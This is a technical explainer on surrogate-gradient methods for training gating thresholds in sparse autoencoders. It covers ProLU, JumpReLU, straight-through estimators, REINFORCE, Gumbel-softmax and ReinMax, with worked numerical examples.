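# Training a gating threshold that has no gradient: surrogate gradients in sparse autoencoders

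## What does a gating bias do, and why does it get no gradient?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction represents something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Some SAEs give each direction a gating bias, or threshold, whose only effect is to determine whether that direction is included in the sum. A small change in this bias leaves the output unchanged for almost every input, so its gradient is zero and ordinary training cannot adjust it. A surrogate gradient is a signal that researchers use in place of a missing or useless gradient.

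In *ProLU*, Glen Taggart (2024) trained a gating bias of this kind with surrogate gradients. SAEs with learned thresholds have since become common. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports using them for the Qwen3 models.

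### The autoencoder and its loss

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor units for explaining what the model computes. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) starts from one explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a layer with n dimensions encodes far more than n concepts as directions, which is possible because only a few are active on any one input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. The idea comes from older work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing. The classical methods usually solve a new optimisation problem for each input, which does not scale to language models, whereas an SAE predicts the coefficients with a single encoder (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

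The encoder and decoder are short enough to write out. For an activation vector x,

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each entry of f(x) is the output of one latent, a hidden unit with its own row in W_enc, its own bias in b_enc and its own direction, a column of W_dec. The encoder's linear output for a latent, before the ReLU, is the latent's pre-activation. The vector x̂ is the reconstruction. The usual training loss adds two terms:

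L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' outputs multiplied by a coefficient λ. A larger λ gives a sparser autoencoder.

Training lowers this loss by gradient descent. For each batch of activations, backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the network to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. The optimiser then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a parameter's derivative is always zero, the parameter keeps its initial value.

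The aim is to keep L0, the number of active latents, small. But a latent counts as one whether its output is 0.2 or 0.19, so the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, and a penalty on L0 gives gradient descent no useful gradient. L1 does fall when the output drops from 0.2 to 0.19, which is why it became the standard substitute. However, an SAE could halve its L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents, by halving all its latents and doubling all its decoder columns. To prevent this, training code usually holds each decoder column at length one.

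Sparsity trades off against reconstruction, so researchers compare SAEs by their Pareto frontier, the best reconstruction attainable at each level of sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured reconstruction by splicing x̂ into the language model in place of x. The score is 100% if the model predicts text as well as before, and 0% if it does as badly as with the activations set to zero. They trained ordinary ReLU SAEs with 196,608 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 7B. One run averaged 10.4 active latents per input and scored 91.9%, another averaged 27.8 and scored 97.2%, and a third averaged 46.4 and scored 98.0%. A further run averaged 49.4 and scored only 95.3%, which puts it below the frontier because the run with 27.8 was both sparser and better at reconstruction.

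The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of latent values, because it penalizes a latent's size as well as its presence. The Gated SAE paper illustrates this with a single latent whose correct output is 1, with λ = 1. If the latent outputs f, the loss is (1 − f)² + f. The loss is 1 at the correct value, but its minimum is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, at f = 1/2. The trained latent therefore outputs 1/2 instead of 1, with no gain in sparsity, because it is on in both cases. More generally, the minimum is λ/2 below the correct value, for any correct value larger than λ/2.

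This shrinkage also appears in real models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed a ratio γ that equals 1 when the reconstructions have the right overall scale and falls below 1 when they are too small. The layer 20 run with 10.4 active latents had γ = 0.77, so multiplying its reconstructions by about 1.3 would have given the best fit. The run with 46.4 latents, trained with a third of the penalty, had γ = 0.87. Some runs in which most of the latents had died (they almost never activated) don't follow this pattern, and one of them had γ = 2.18.

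### One bias, two jobs

The encoder bias also distorts sizes, but through a different mechanism. Let m be the dot product of a latent's encoder row with the centred input x − b_dec, and let b be the latent's entry in b_enc. A ReLU SAE outputs ReLU(m + b) for that latent. The dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap and other active concepts contribute to m. As a result, m is seldom exactly zero even when the latent's own concept is absent. A negative b screens out this interference. With b = −0.5, an m of 0.3 gives an output of 0.

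The same b is then subtracted from every output that survives. An m of 0.7 gives 0.2, and an m of 2 gives 1.5. No single rescaling corrects every output. Multiplying by 1.5 gives the right value for m = 1.5, but an m of 0.7 gives 0.3 and an m of 3 gives 3.75. Taggart notes that a latent with a nonzero encoder bias reproduces the right size at only one point. If a concept appears at widely varying strengths, most of them will be reproduced incorrectly.

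The Gated SAE paper illustrates the resulting dilemma with a toy example. Suppose a concept is present half the time. When it is absent, m follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1; when it is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 0.5. With b = 0, the output sizes are right, but the latent fires on half of the inputs where the concept is absent. With b = −1, it fires on only about 16% of those inputs and misses only about 2% of the real cases, but the typical real case comes out as 1 instead of 2. Doubling the output corrects the typical case but not the others: 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer the example as an aid to intuition and did not test it on real activations, but they suspect it explains why SAE latents are often easy to interpret at high outputs and noisy near zero. The L1 penalty on a false alarm of size 0.01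 is very small, so lowering the bias far enough to remove it would barely reduce the penalty.

Konda, Memisevic and Krueger had reached the same diagnosis ten years earlier, with autoencoders for small images, in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features* (2014). They noticed that the usual ways of regularising an autoencoder drive its hidden biases to large negative values. They attributed this to each hidden unit both selecting which weight vectors take part in a reconstruction and supplying the coefficients that combine them. They then analysed the inputs that a ReLU autoencoder reproduces perfectly. Without biases, a group of units with orthogonal weight vectors can reproduce every point in the space those vectors span. A fixed nonzero bias shifts the reconstruction, so orthogonal weights are no longer optimal, and the group drifts towards reproducing a single point,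 much as a clustering algorithm would.

They also trained an autoencoder with biases in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then replaced its activations with bias-free ReLUs for the test. A classifier that read the new outputs was much more accurate. The negative bias was useful while the features were forming but harmful in the encoding. This experiment tested image recognition, so it provides little direct evidence about reconstructing a language model's activations, but the mechanism is the same.

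### Functions that separate the jobs

The remedy is to let one quantity decide whether the latent is on and another decide its size. The deciding part is a gate, a step function that is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Konda and colleagues multiplied such a gate by the linear response and called the result the truncated rectified function, or TRec:

TRec(m) = m if m > θ, otherwise 0

They set θ to 1.0 for every hidden unit in most experiments, trained on reconstruction error alone with no sparsity penalty, and removed the threshold at test time. They thought a single shared value was unlikely to be optimal, but the resulting autoencoders often matched or beat the regularised ones they were compared with. A fixed threshold can therefore work without a gradient. In one later experiment they searched over thresholds and settled on 0.7. Such a search is feasible for one shared threshold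 but not for an SAE with 131,072 latents, each of which may need its own.

Taggart's function gives each latent its own number, written as a bias:

ProLU(m, b) = m if m > 0 and m + b > 0, otherwise 0

Here b is a gating bias, which appears in the condition for turning a latent on but not in the latent's output. Once a latent is on, doubling the centred input doubles the latent's output, which Taggart calls scale consistency.

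A negative b sets a threshold at −b, so with b = −0.5 the latent switches on when m exceeds 0.5. A positive b has no effect, because m + b is positive whenever m is. The latent then switches on whenever m is positive, so b = 0.2 and b = 3 give the same function as b = 0. In the discussion under the post, Taggart estimated that 80 to 99% of the learned biases were negative, based on a rough impression from histograms saved during training.

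JumpReLU, the version in widest use, puts the threshold in the formula directly:

JumpReLU(z) = z·H(z − θ)

H is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones, and θ is positive. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used this activation function, JumpReLU, in SAEs with a separate learned θ for each latent. The paper took the name from earlier work on defending classifiers and noted that the function had already appeared as TRec. David Krueger, one of TRec's inventors, had told Taggart the same thing in a comment on the ProLU post. Taggart agreed and described the new contribution as a threshold for each latent and a way to learn it.

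For a negative gating bias, then, ProLU(m, b) is exactly JumpReLU(m) with θ = −b. The SAEs that use them differ only in that a JumpReLU SAE still has an ordinary encoder bias in its pre-activation, z = m + b_enc. For each latent, θ sets where it switches on, and b_enc sets the zero point from which its size is measured. ProLU has an adjustable threshold but fixes the zero point at m = 0. Either function solves the toy example above, with a threshold at 1 and sizes measured from 0.

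The outputs below compare a ReLU with bias −0.5 and a gate with its threshold at 0.5.

| m | ReLU(m − 0.5) | ProLU(m, −0.5), or JumpReLU(m) with θ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Both functions output 0 for the same inputs. Above the threshold, the ReLU rises gradually from 0, while the gated function jumps to the full value of m. The gate stops the bias from distorting activation sizes, but it does not by itself remove shrinkage, because an L1 penalty still grows with the size of each activation. Taggart trained ProLU's best configuration at high sparsity with an L1 penalty, and the Gated SAE paper criticises it for this reason. JumpReLU SAEs penalise L0 instead of L1.

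### The zero gradient in numbers

If a latent has m = 0.7 and b = −0.5, its ReLU outputs 0.2. Moving b to −0.51 lowers the output to 0.19. The output changes by as much as b does, so its derivative with respect to b is 1, and backpropagation gives b a useful gradient. Training can then lower b when the output is too large and raise it when the output is too small. The L1 penalty reaches b by the same path and pushes it down a little for every input on which the latent is active.

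ProLU's output stays at 0.7, so its derivative with respect to b is 0. The chain rule multiplies the error signal at the latent by this derivative, so b gets no gradient however good or bad the reconstruction is. An L1 penalty does not help, because it also depends on b only through the output. An L0 penalty does not help either, because it is a sum of step functions and is just as flat. A JumpReLU SAE has the same problem, because its threshold appears only inside step functions in both terms of the loss. The encoder rows do get a gradient, because an active latent's output rises one for one with m, so the rest of the network trains while the thresholds stay at their starting values.

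The change in b does alter the output for some inputs. For a sample with m = 0.505, the gate is open at b = −0.5, because 0.505 − 0.5 is positive, and closed at b = −0.51. ProLU's output jumps from 0.505 to 0 at b = −0.505. It has no finite derivative with respect to b at that point, and the derivative is 0 on either side. The ReLU also has no derivative at its corner, but it is continuous there, so its derivatives elsewhere account for its whole rise. ProLU's derivatives with respect to b account for none of the change in its output, because all of it happens at the jump, which backpropagation does not capture.

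The jumps affect the loss. Suppose the input lies along the latent's decoder direction with size m, so the reconstruction is perfect when the latent is on and has error m² when it is off. Suppose also that an L0 penalty adds λ = 0.3 to the loss for each active latent. For the sample at 0.7, the loss is 0.3 with the latent on and 0.49 with it off, so the latent should stay on. For the sample at 0.505, the loss is 0.3 with the latent on and about 0.255 with it off, so moving b from −0.5 to −0.51 turns the latent off and lowers the loss by 0.045. The gradient with respect to b is exactly zero for both samples.

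The loss averaged over a large dataset changes almost smoothly as the threshold moves. If m is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is 0.1917 with the threshold at 0.50 and 0.1912 at 0.51. It falls because one sample in a hundred lies between the two thresholds, and switching those samples off reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. The average keeps falling until the threshold reaches about 0.548, the square root of λ, and then rises again, to 0.1920 at 0.60. This curve has no steps. A finite dataset does produce steps, but they are tiny with billions of samples, such as the eight billion tokens on which Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their JumpReLU SAEs.

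So the expected loss has an ordinary slope in the threshold even though each sample's loss has none. The JumpReLU paper builds its training method on this observation. For a ReLU, the average of the samples' derivatives equals the derivative of the average loss, but a jump breaks that equality. Backpropagation computes the average of the samples' derivatives, which for the gate is 0 at every threshold. In this example, the derivative of the average loss is −0.05 when the threshold is 0.5.

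## What can stand in for a missing gradient?

Write u = z − θ for the amount by which a latent's pre-activation exceeds its threshold, and g = H(u) for the gate. The chain rule gives the threshold's gradient as a product:

dL/dθ = (dL/dg) · (dg/du) · (du/dθ)

The last factor is −1. The first, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate's output, is usually informative. The problem is dg/du, which is zero on both sides of the jump. Two approaches that predate SAEs address this. One replaces dg/du with another number. The other makes the gate random, so that the average loss depends smoothly on the probability that the gate is on.

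### From the perceptron to the straight-through estimator

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the 1950s, is a single unit with output y = H(w·x). Given a target t of 0 or 1 and a small step size η, it learns by the rule

w ← w + η(t − y)x

If the loss is ½(y − t)², the chain rule gives the gradient (y − t) · H′(w·x) · x, which is zero because H′ is zero. Replacing H′ with 1, the derivative of the identity function, and taking a gradient descent step gives Rosenblatt's rule. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu et al., 2019) traces the modern method back to this substitution.

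Geoffrey Hinton extended the idea to multilayer networks in a 2012 online course. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) credit lecture 15b of that course for the rule of backpropagating through a hard threshold as if it were the identity. The slides for that lecture (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*) cover deep autoencoders and do not contain the rule, so Hinton may have stated it only aloud.

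A similar method does appear in lecture 9c of the course, *Using noise as a regularizer*. Hinton took a network of logistic units, each of which computes a number p between 0 and 1. In the forward pass, the unit outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The backward pass proceeds as if the unit had output p itself, so the gradient is multiplied by the logistic function's slope, p(1 − p), instead of by 1 as in the identity rule. Hinton said this was nearly correct if each unit contributes only a little to the units above it. The noise was meant to prevent overfitting. The network trained more slowly and fitted its training data worse, but did significantly better on test data.

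Bengio and colleagues named the identity version the straight-through estimator. They wanted gates that would let a network skip most of its computation on any given input. Their test network classified handwritten digits with 2,000 linear hidden units, each multiplied by its own gate, and a penalty kept about 10% of the gates on. TRec and JumpReLU also multiply a linear response by a gate, but in this network a separate subnetwork computed the gates. Straight-through gates gave a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven variants compared, while ordinary rectifiers used as gates gave 1.60%. The gap is 21 images on the standard test set of 10,000 digits. The experiment therefore shows that the method can train a gate, but it is little evidence that the method beats the alternatives. Bengio and colleagues also tried multiplying by the sigmoid's slope, as in lecture 9c, and got better results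 without it.

The term "straight-through estimator" (STE) now usually refers more broadly to any surrogate that keeps the hard step in the forward pass but uses a made-up derivative, called a pseudo-derivative, in the backward pass.

### Pseudo-derivatives for a deterministic gate

Let D(u) be the pseudo-derivative that replaces dg/du. The surrogate gradient for the threshold is then −(dL/dg) · D(u), averaged over the batch. These are the common choices, where σ is the logistic sigmoid:

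| Pseudo-derivative | D(u) | Samples that affect the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 1 | all |
| ReLU | 1 if u > 0, otherwise 0 | those with the gate on |
| Clipped ReLU | 1 if 0 < u < 1, otherwise 0 | those with the gate on by less than 1 |
| Clipped identity | 1 if −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | those within 1 of the threshold |
| Sigmoid | kσ(ku)(1 − σ(ku)) | all, but mainly those within a few multiples of 1/k |
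| Window | 1/ε if −ε/2 < u < ε/2, otherwise 0 | those within ε/2 of the threshold |

These surrogate gradients all keep the hard threshold in the forward pass. They are generally biased, meaning that their average over the data differs from the slope of the average loss. They add no randomness of their own, so the only noise comes from the choice of batch. A narrow window increases this noise because few samples fall inside it.

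The clipped identity came into use with networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Clipping stops the gradient for a unit already far from its switching point. According to Yin and colleagues, the ReLU and clipped-ReLU derivatives came later, for activations with more than two discrete levels. These activations form a staircase that follows the ReLU's slope on average, so the ReLU is a natural stand-in. A single gate has only one step, so it resembles the ReLU much less.

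The sigmoid and the window are the slopes of curves that replace the gate's jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise. For the sigmoid, the curve is σ(ku). For the window, it is a straight ramp whose width, ε, is called the bandwidth. In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use such curves to differentiate simulations full of if-statements, and describe the trade-off in choosing their width. If the curve is too steep, the gradient vanishes except very close to the threshold. If it is too gentle, the slope is weak everywhere. They suggest matching the width to the range over which the step's input is likely to vary.

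Standard software computes derivatives automatically, so a programmer has to give it a formula whose value is the hard gate and whose derivative is the soft curve's. A common trick is to write

g = H(u) + σ(ku) − stop(σ(ku))

where stop returns its argument unchanged but tells the software to treat it as a constant. The two sigmoid terms cancel in the forward pass, so g is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass only the middle term has a derivative.

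### Gates that switch at random

Now let the gate be on with probability p = σ(a), where a is a number the network computes. Write L₁ for the loss with the gate on and L₀ for the loss with it off. The average loss is pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀, and its derivative with respect to a is

p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₀)

This is a true gradient, and it exists for each input separately. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi, 2025) gives the general form, in which any smooth increasing function can replace σ. L₁ − L₀ is hard to compute because a forward pass computes the loss for only one state of the gate. Trying both states of every gate takes two forward passes per gate, which is far too many for a large network.

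The score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, needs only one pass. It uses

(g − p)L

where L is the loss that actually occurred. The gate is on with probability p, which gives (1 − p)L₁, and off with probability 1 − p, which gives −pL₀. The average is the true gradient exactly. The forward pass stays hard, and the method does not even need backpropagation, since each gate uses only its own state and the total loss. But the total loss also reflects what every other gate happened to do, and this makes the estimate very noisy. Subtracting a constant baseline from L reduces the noise without changing the average. Even so, Bengio and colleagues had to train their REINFORCE gates with a learning rate 100 times smaller than the rest of the network, and ended with a test error of 1.89%.

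A straight-through estimator approximates L₁ − L₀ by dL/dg, the slope of the loss at whichever state the gate took. The approximation is exact if the loss is linear in g. Otherwise, the slope can have the wrong sign. For example, let the loss be (g − 0.7)² and let p be 0.8. The loss is 0.09 with the gate on and 0.49 with it off, so a should rise. The true gradient is 0.16 × (0.09 − 0.49) = −0.064, but the slope dL/dg is 0.6 at g = 1 and −1.4 at g = 0. ReinMax, in the last row, refines the straight-through estimator and is explained below.

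| Estimator | Formula | Gate on | Gate off | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | (g − p)L | 0.018 | −0.392 | −0.064 | 0.164 |
| REINFORCE, best baseline | (g − p)(L − 0.41) | −0.064 | −0.064 | −0.064 | 0 |
| Straight-through, identity | dL/dg | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Straight-through, sigmoid | p(1 − p) · dL/dg | 0.096 | −0.224 | 0.032 | 0.128 |
| ReinMax | ½(1 − p) · dL/dg if on, ½p · dL/dg if off | 0.06 | −0.56 | −0.064 | 0.248 |

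Both straight-through versions have the wrong sign on average. When the gate is on, its output of 1 overshoots 0.7, so the local slope points towards a smaller output. But the gate can only output 0 or 1, and 0 gives a higher loss. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer, which is true when the loss only rises or only falls as g goes from 0 to 1. Here the loss falls to zero at 0.7 and then rises. The baseline in the second row is perfect only because there is one gate and a fixed input. With many gates, their joint randomness remains.

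Continuous relaxation changes the forward pass as well. The Gumbel-softmax method, which two groups introduced independently in 2016, replaces a random choice among several options with a soft one. For a single gate it reduces to

g̃ = σ((a + ln v − ln(1 − v))/τ)

where v is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ sets how soft the gate is. As τ falls towards 0, g̃ becomes a hard gate that is on with probability σ(a). At any higher temperature, backpropagation gives an unbiased gradient of the average relaxed loss, which is not the loss of a hard gate. In the case above, a soft gate can sit at 0.7 and have no loss at all.

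Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but makes the gradient estimates noisier. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues showed this on a random walk that steps up with probability 0.4 and down otherwise. The derivative of its expected position after t steps, with respect to that probability, is 2t. At τ = 0.1, the estimates averaged close to the right value but varied widely. At τ = 1, they varied little, but their average drifted further from the right value with each step. τ = 0.5 was a workable compromise. A straight-through version uses the hard gate in the forward pass and the soft gate's derivative in the backward pass. Walker and colleagues note that it is biased at every temperature, though it usually gives a better tradeoff between bias and noise than the fully soft version.

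A soft gate also never closes completely, which is a drawback where the aim is sparsity. The hard concrete gate, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018 to remove unneeded weights from networks, gets round this by stretching and clipping:

g = min(1, max(0, 1.2g̃ − 0.1))

Any g̃ below about 0.083 now gives exactly 0, and any above about 0.917 gives exactly 1. The gate is soft and passes a gradient to a only between these values, so the forward pass is hard on some samples and soft on others. The gradient is unbiased for this partly soft gate but biased for a gate that can only be on or off.

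Another method, which is unbiased, follows the jumps themselves. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues describe it with a coin that lands heads with probability p. Raising p by a tiny amount δ turns a given tails into heads with probability δ/(1 − p). The method therefore gives each tails outcome a weight of 1/(1 − p), multiplies it by the size of the jump, and recovers the correct derivative on average. To do this, the program has to compute what would have happened after the jump. With many random choices, it can follow only a sample of the alternatives, which makes the estimate noisy again.

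Surrogates for deterministic gates can also be interpreted by treating the gates as if they were noisy. Walker and colleagues show that the usual backward pass through hard units has the same form as the straight-through approximation in a network of noisy units, with the pseudo-derivative equal to the slope of each unit's firing probability. Using the sigmoid's derivative is therefore equivalent to assuming logistic noise at the gate. The forward pass has no such noise, so this explains where the formula comes from but doesn't guarantee that it works for a deterministic gate.

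### ReinMax and its successors

ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the straight-through estimator for curvature. The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the loss at one end of the interval from g = 0 to g = 1, while ReinMax averages the slopes at both ends, as the trapezoid rule does. It reweights the slope at the sampled state by how rarely that state occurs, so it doesn't need a second forward pass. The average is exact for a quadratic loss, which is why ReinMax gets −0.064 in the table. The reweighting also amplifies rare outcomes, so its standard deviation is nearly twice that of the sigmoid straight-through estimator.

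In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured this noise in an autoencoder that encodes images of digits as a few sampled categories. The standard deviation of the gradient was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They proposed two variants, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, that average out part of the noise but add some bias and take about three times the computation. On the smallest code they tested, the final training loss was 136.4 with the straight-through estimator, 125.1 with ReinMax and 124.9 with ReinMax-CV. On the code with the most categories per variable, it was 114.0 with the straight-through estimator, 101.1 with ReinMax and 100.2 with ReinMax-Rao. Most of the gain therefore came from ReinMax's original curvature correction, and plain ReinMax did best on one of the six code sizes.

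But less bias does not always mean better training. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) introduces REDGE, a family of estimators that turn random noise into a nearly discrete choice in several small steps. With a single step, REDGE reduces to the straight-through estimator, and a variant reduces to ReinMax. In one test, the estimators steered a weak Sudoku model that solved about 1% of puzzles unaided. REDGE raised this to 89%, the strongest older methods levelled off in the mid-80s, and the straight-through estimator did much worse. The penalty used for steering was a sum of squares, for which the straight-through approximation is poor and ReinMax is exact. When the task was to steer an image generator towards a text prompt, the straight-through estimator did about as well as REDGE, and ReinMax did far worse than both.

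With the other gates held fixed, an SAE's reconstruction error is quadratic in each gate, so ReinMax would be exact for a gate that switched at random. But the gates in ProLU and JumpReLU are deterministic, so they have no probability to reweight by.

### Two meanings of "synthetic gradient"

Taggart calls the surrogates in ProLU "synthetic gradients", a term that already had another meaning. Jaderberg and colleagues had used it in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (2016) for gradients predicted by a small network. In ordinary backpropagation, a layer cannot update its weights until the layers above it have finished their forward and backward passes. Jaderberg's group attached a small network to the layer and trained it to predict the layer's gradient from its output, so the layer could update without waiting.

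A predictor of this kind learns from a real gradient. It would be useless for a gating bias, because the real gradient there is zero and a well-trained predictor would output zero. Taggart's version replaces the zero with a fixed formula rather than a predictor, which makes it a relative of the straight-through estimator.

### One gate, two distributions

For a deterministic gate with one threshold, we can compare a surrogate with the true gradient by hand. Let the input s lie between 0 and 1, let g = H(s − θ), and let the loss be (g − s)². The gate rounds s to 0 or 1, and the best threshold is 0.5.

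Raising θ by a tiny amount δ switches off the samples between θ and θ + δ. If f(θ) is the density of samples at the threshold, they make up a share f(θ)δ of the data. The loss of each goes from (1 − θ)² to θ², a change of 2θ − 1. The true gradient of the expected loss is therefore

f(θ)(2θ − 1)

It depends on the data only through the density at the threshold, and it is zero only at θ = 0.5 or where that density is zero.

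The identity surrogate for a single sample is −2(g − s), and its average is

2(mean of s − share of samples with the gate on)

This depends on all of the data, including samples far from the threshold. It is zero when the fraction of samples with the gate on equals the average of s, whether or not those are the right samples.

If s is uniform, its mean is ½ and the gate is on for a fraction 1 − θ of samples. The surrogate's average is 2(½ − (1 − θ)) = 2θ − 1. The density is 1 everywhere, so the true gradient is also 2θ − 1, and the surrogate's average matches it at every threshold.

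If the density is instead 2s, so that large inputs are more common, the true gradient becomes 2θ(2θ − 1) and the optimum stays at 0.5. The mean of s is now ⅔ and the gate is on for a share 1 − θ² of the samples, so the surrogate's average is 2θ² − ⅔. Gradient descent settles where this average is zero, at θ = 0.577, with an expected loss of 0.090 against 0.083 at the optimum. Between 0.5 and 0.577 the surrogate's average has the wrong sign. At θ = 0.55, the true gradient is 0.11 and the surrogate's average is −0.06, so on average the updates raise a threshold that is already too high. More data or a smaller step size would not help, because the average itself is wrong.

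On the same problem, the clipped identity is no improvement on the plain identity, because every sample lies within 1 of the threshold. The ReLU derivative is much worse. It is nonzero only for samples with the gate on, and the output of 1 is too large for all of them, so it raises θ all the way towards 1 under either distribution. At θ = 1 the gate never opens, and the loss is 0.33 for uniform inputs and 0.5 for the skewed ones. But in the two-layer network that Yin and colleagues analysed, the ReLU derivative provably lowers the loss and the identity can fail, so neither is better in general.

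With a window of width 0.1, the threshold settles at 0.522 on the skewed inputs, and the loss is 0.084. The window uses only samples near the threshold, so it effectively estimates the density there. Narrowing it to 0.02 brings the threshold to 0.505, but then only about 2% of the samples contribute to each update.

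## How did ProLU train its gating bias?

Taggart's two surrogates for ProLU use every input that activates the latent, not just those in a window near the threshold. An activation far above the threshold therefore moves the gating bias at least as much as one just above it. In the rounding example above, a surrogate of this kind drove the threshold to a useless value. Taggart's SAEs still beat ordinary ones, and Taggart was unsure why.

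### Scale consistency

*ProLU* turns the complaint about distorted sizes into formal requirements on a single latent. Subtract the decoder bias from the input to get v = x − b_dec, and write F(v) for the latent's output. Taggart asks for these properties:

- If F(v₁) and F(v₂) are both positive, then F(v₁ + v₂) = F(v₁) + F(v₂).
- If F(v) is positive and k > 1, then F(kv) = kF(v).
- If the bias is negative, there is a size η at which F(ηv) is still 0, while F is positive for any larger multiple of v. (This assumes that v points in a direction the latent responds to.)

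Taggart calls the two equations conditional linearity and the last property a noise suppression threshold. The equations hold only for active latents. k must exceed 1 because shrinking an input can take it below the threshold.

A ReLU with a bias of −0.5 breaks both equations, since doubling an input with m = 1 raises the output from 0.5 to 1.5. A ReLU without a bias satisfies them but has no threshold. ProLU satisfies both equations and has a threshold.

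These requirements also make the gradient problem unavoidable. If doubling an active input must double the output, the output has to be a fixed multiple of m everywhere above the threshold. The output of a latent with a threshold of 0.5 therefore has to jump from 0 to that multiple of 0.5 as soon as the latent switches on. Above the jump, the output depends only on m, so its derivative with respect to b is zero. A smoother function would have provided a gradient for b, but it would have lost scale consistency near the threshold.

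### Copying the gradient from m to b

Call a sample active if m > 0 and m + b > 0. ProLU's true derivatives are then

∂ProLU/∂m = 1 if active, otherwise 0

∂ProLU/∂b = 0

Taggart's simpler surrogate, ProLU-ReLU, keeps the derivative for m and uses it for b as well. With an asterisk to mark a surrogate,

∂*ProLU/∂b = 1 if active, otherwise 0

The name comes from ReLU(m + b), which depends only on the sum m + b and therefore has the same derivative with respect to each. When b is negative, ReLU(m + b) is active on exactly the same samples as ProLU(m, b), so the two have identical backward rules. But their outputs differ, so the errors passed back from the reconstruction differ too. For m = 0.7 and b = −0.5, the rule uses the derivatives of a ReLU, which would output 0.2, but multiplies them by an error computed from ProLU's output of 0.7.

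ProLU-ReLU can also be written in terms of the pseudo-derivative D from the previous section. ProLU's output is m times the gate, so its surrogate derivative with respect to b is m · D. ProLU-ReLU sets this derivative to 1 on active samples, so D is 1/m on those samples and 0 elsewhere.

### Deriving a surrogate from the step function

The other surrogate, ProLU-STE, starts by writing the function as a product:

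ProLU(m, b) = ReLU(m) · H(m + b)

H is the step function, which Taggart writes as Thresh. The product rule gives

∂*ProLU/∂m = H(m) · H(m + b) + ReLU(m) · D(m + b)

∂*ProLU/∂b = 0 · H(m + b) + ReLU(m) · D(m + b)

The factor H(m) in the upper line is the derivative of ReLU(m). The lower line has a 0 because ReLU(m) does not depend on b. So far this is ordinary calculus, except that D replaces the derivative of the step function.

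Taggart then chose the derivative of ReLU for D, citing its use in training quantised networks. The derivative of ReLU is itself a step function, so D(m + b) = H(m + b), and the step becomes its own derivative. On an active sample every H equals 1 and ReLU(m) equals m, which leaves

∂*ProLU/∂m = 1 + m

∂*ProLU/∂b = m

Both are 0 on inactive samples. ProLU-STE therefore changes the gradient for m too, although m already had a correct one. Taggart recalled that using the surrogate for the bias alone did significantly worse.

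These are the values for a latent with b = −0.5:

| m | Output | True ∂/∂b | ProLU-ReLU ∂*/∂b | ProLU-STE ∂*/∂b | True ∂/∂m (also ProLU-ReLU) | ProLU-STE ∂*/∂m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.505 | 0.505 | 0 | 1 | 0.505 | 1 | 1.505 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 3.0 |

A small change in b could switch the samples at 0.495 and 0.505 on or off, but would not affect the one at 2.0. ProLU-ReLU gives 0.495 no weight and gives 0.505 and 2.0 equal weight. ProLU-STE gives 2.0 about four times the weight of 0.505, so the samples furthest above the threshold influence it most.

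nqgl (2024), in *ProLU PyTorch Implementation*, implements both rules in a few lines of code, which store m and the state of the gate in the forward pass and reuse them in the backward pass.

Taggart found the ProLU-STE formulas by trial, was puzzled that they worked, and looked without success for a more sensible rule that did better. Taggart only later noticed that the formulas could be derived from a straight-through estimator, and still felt that part of the explanation was missing.

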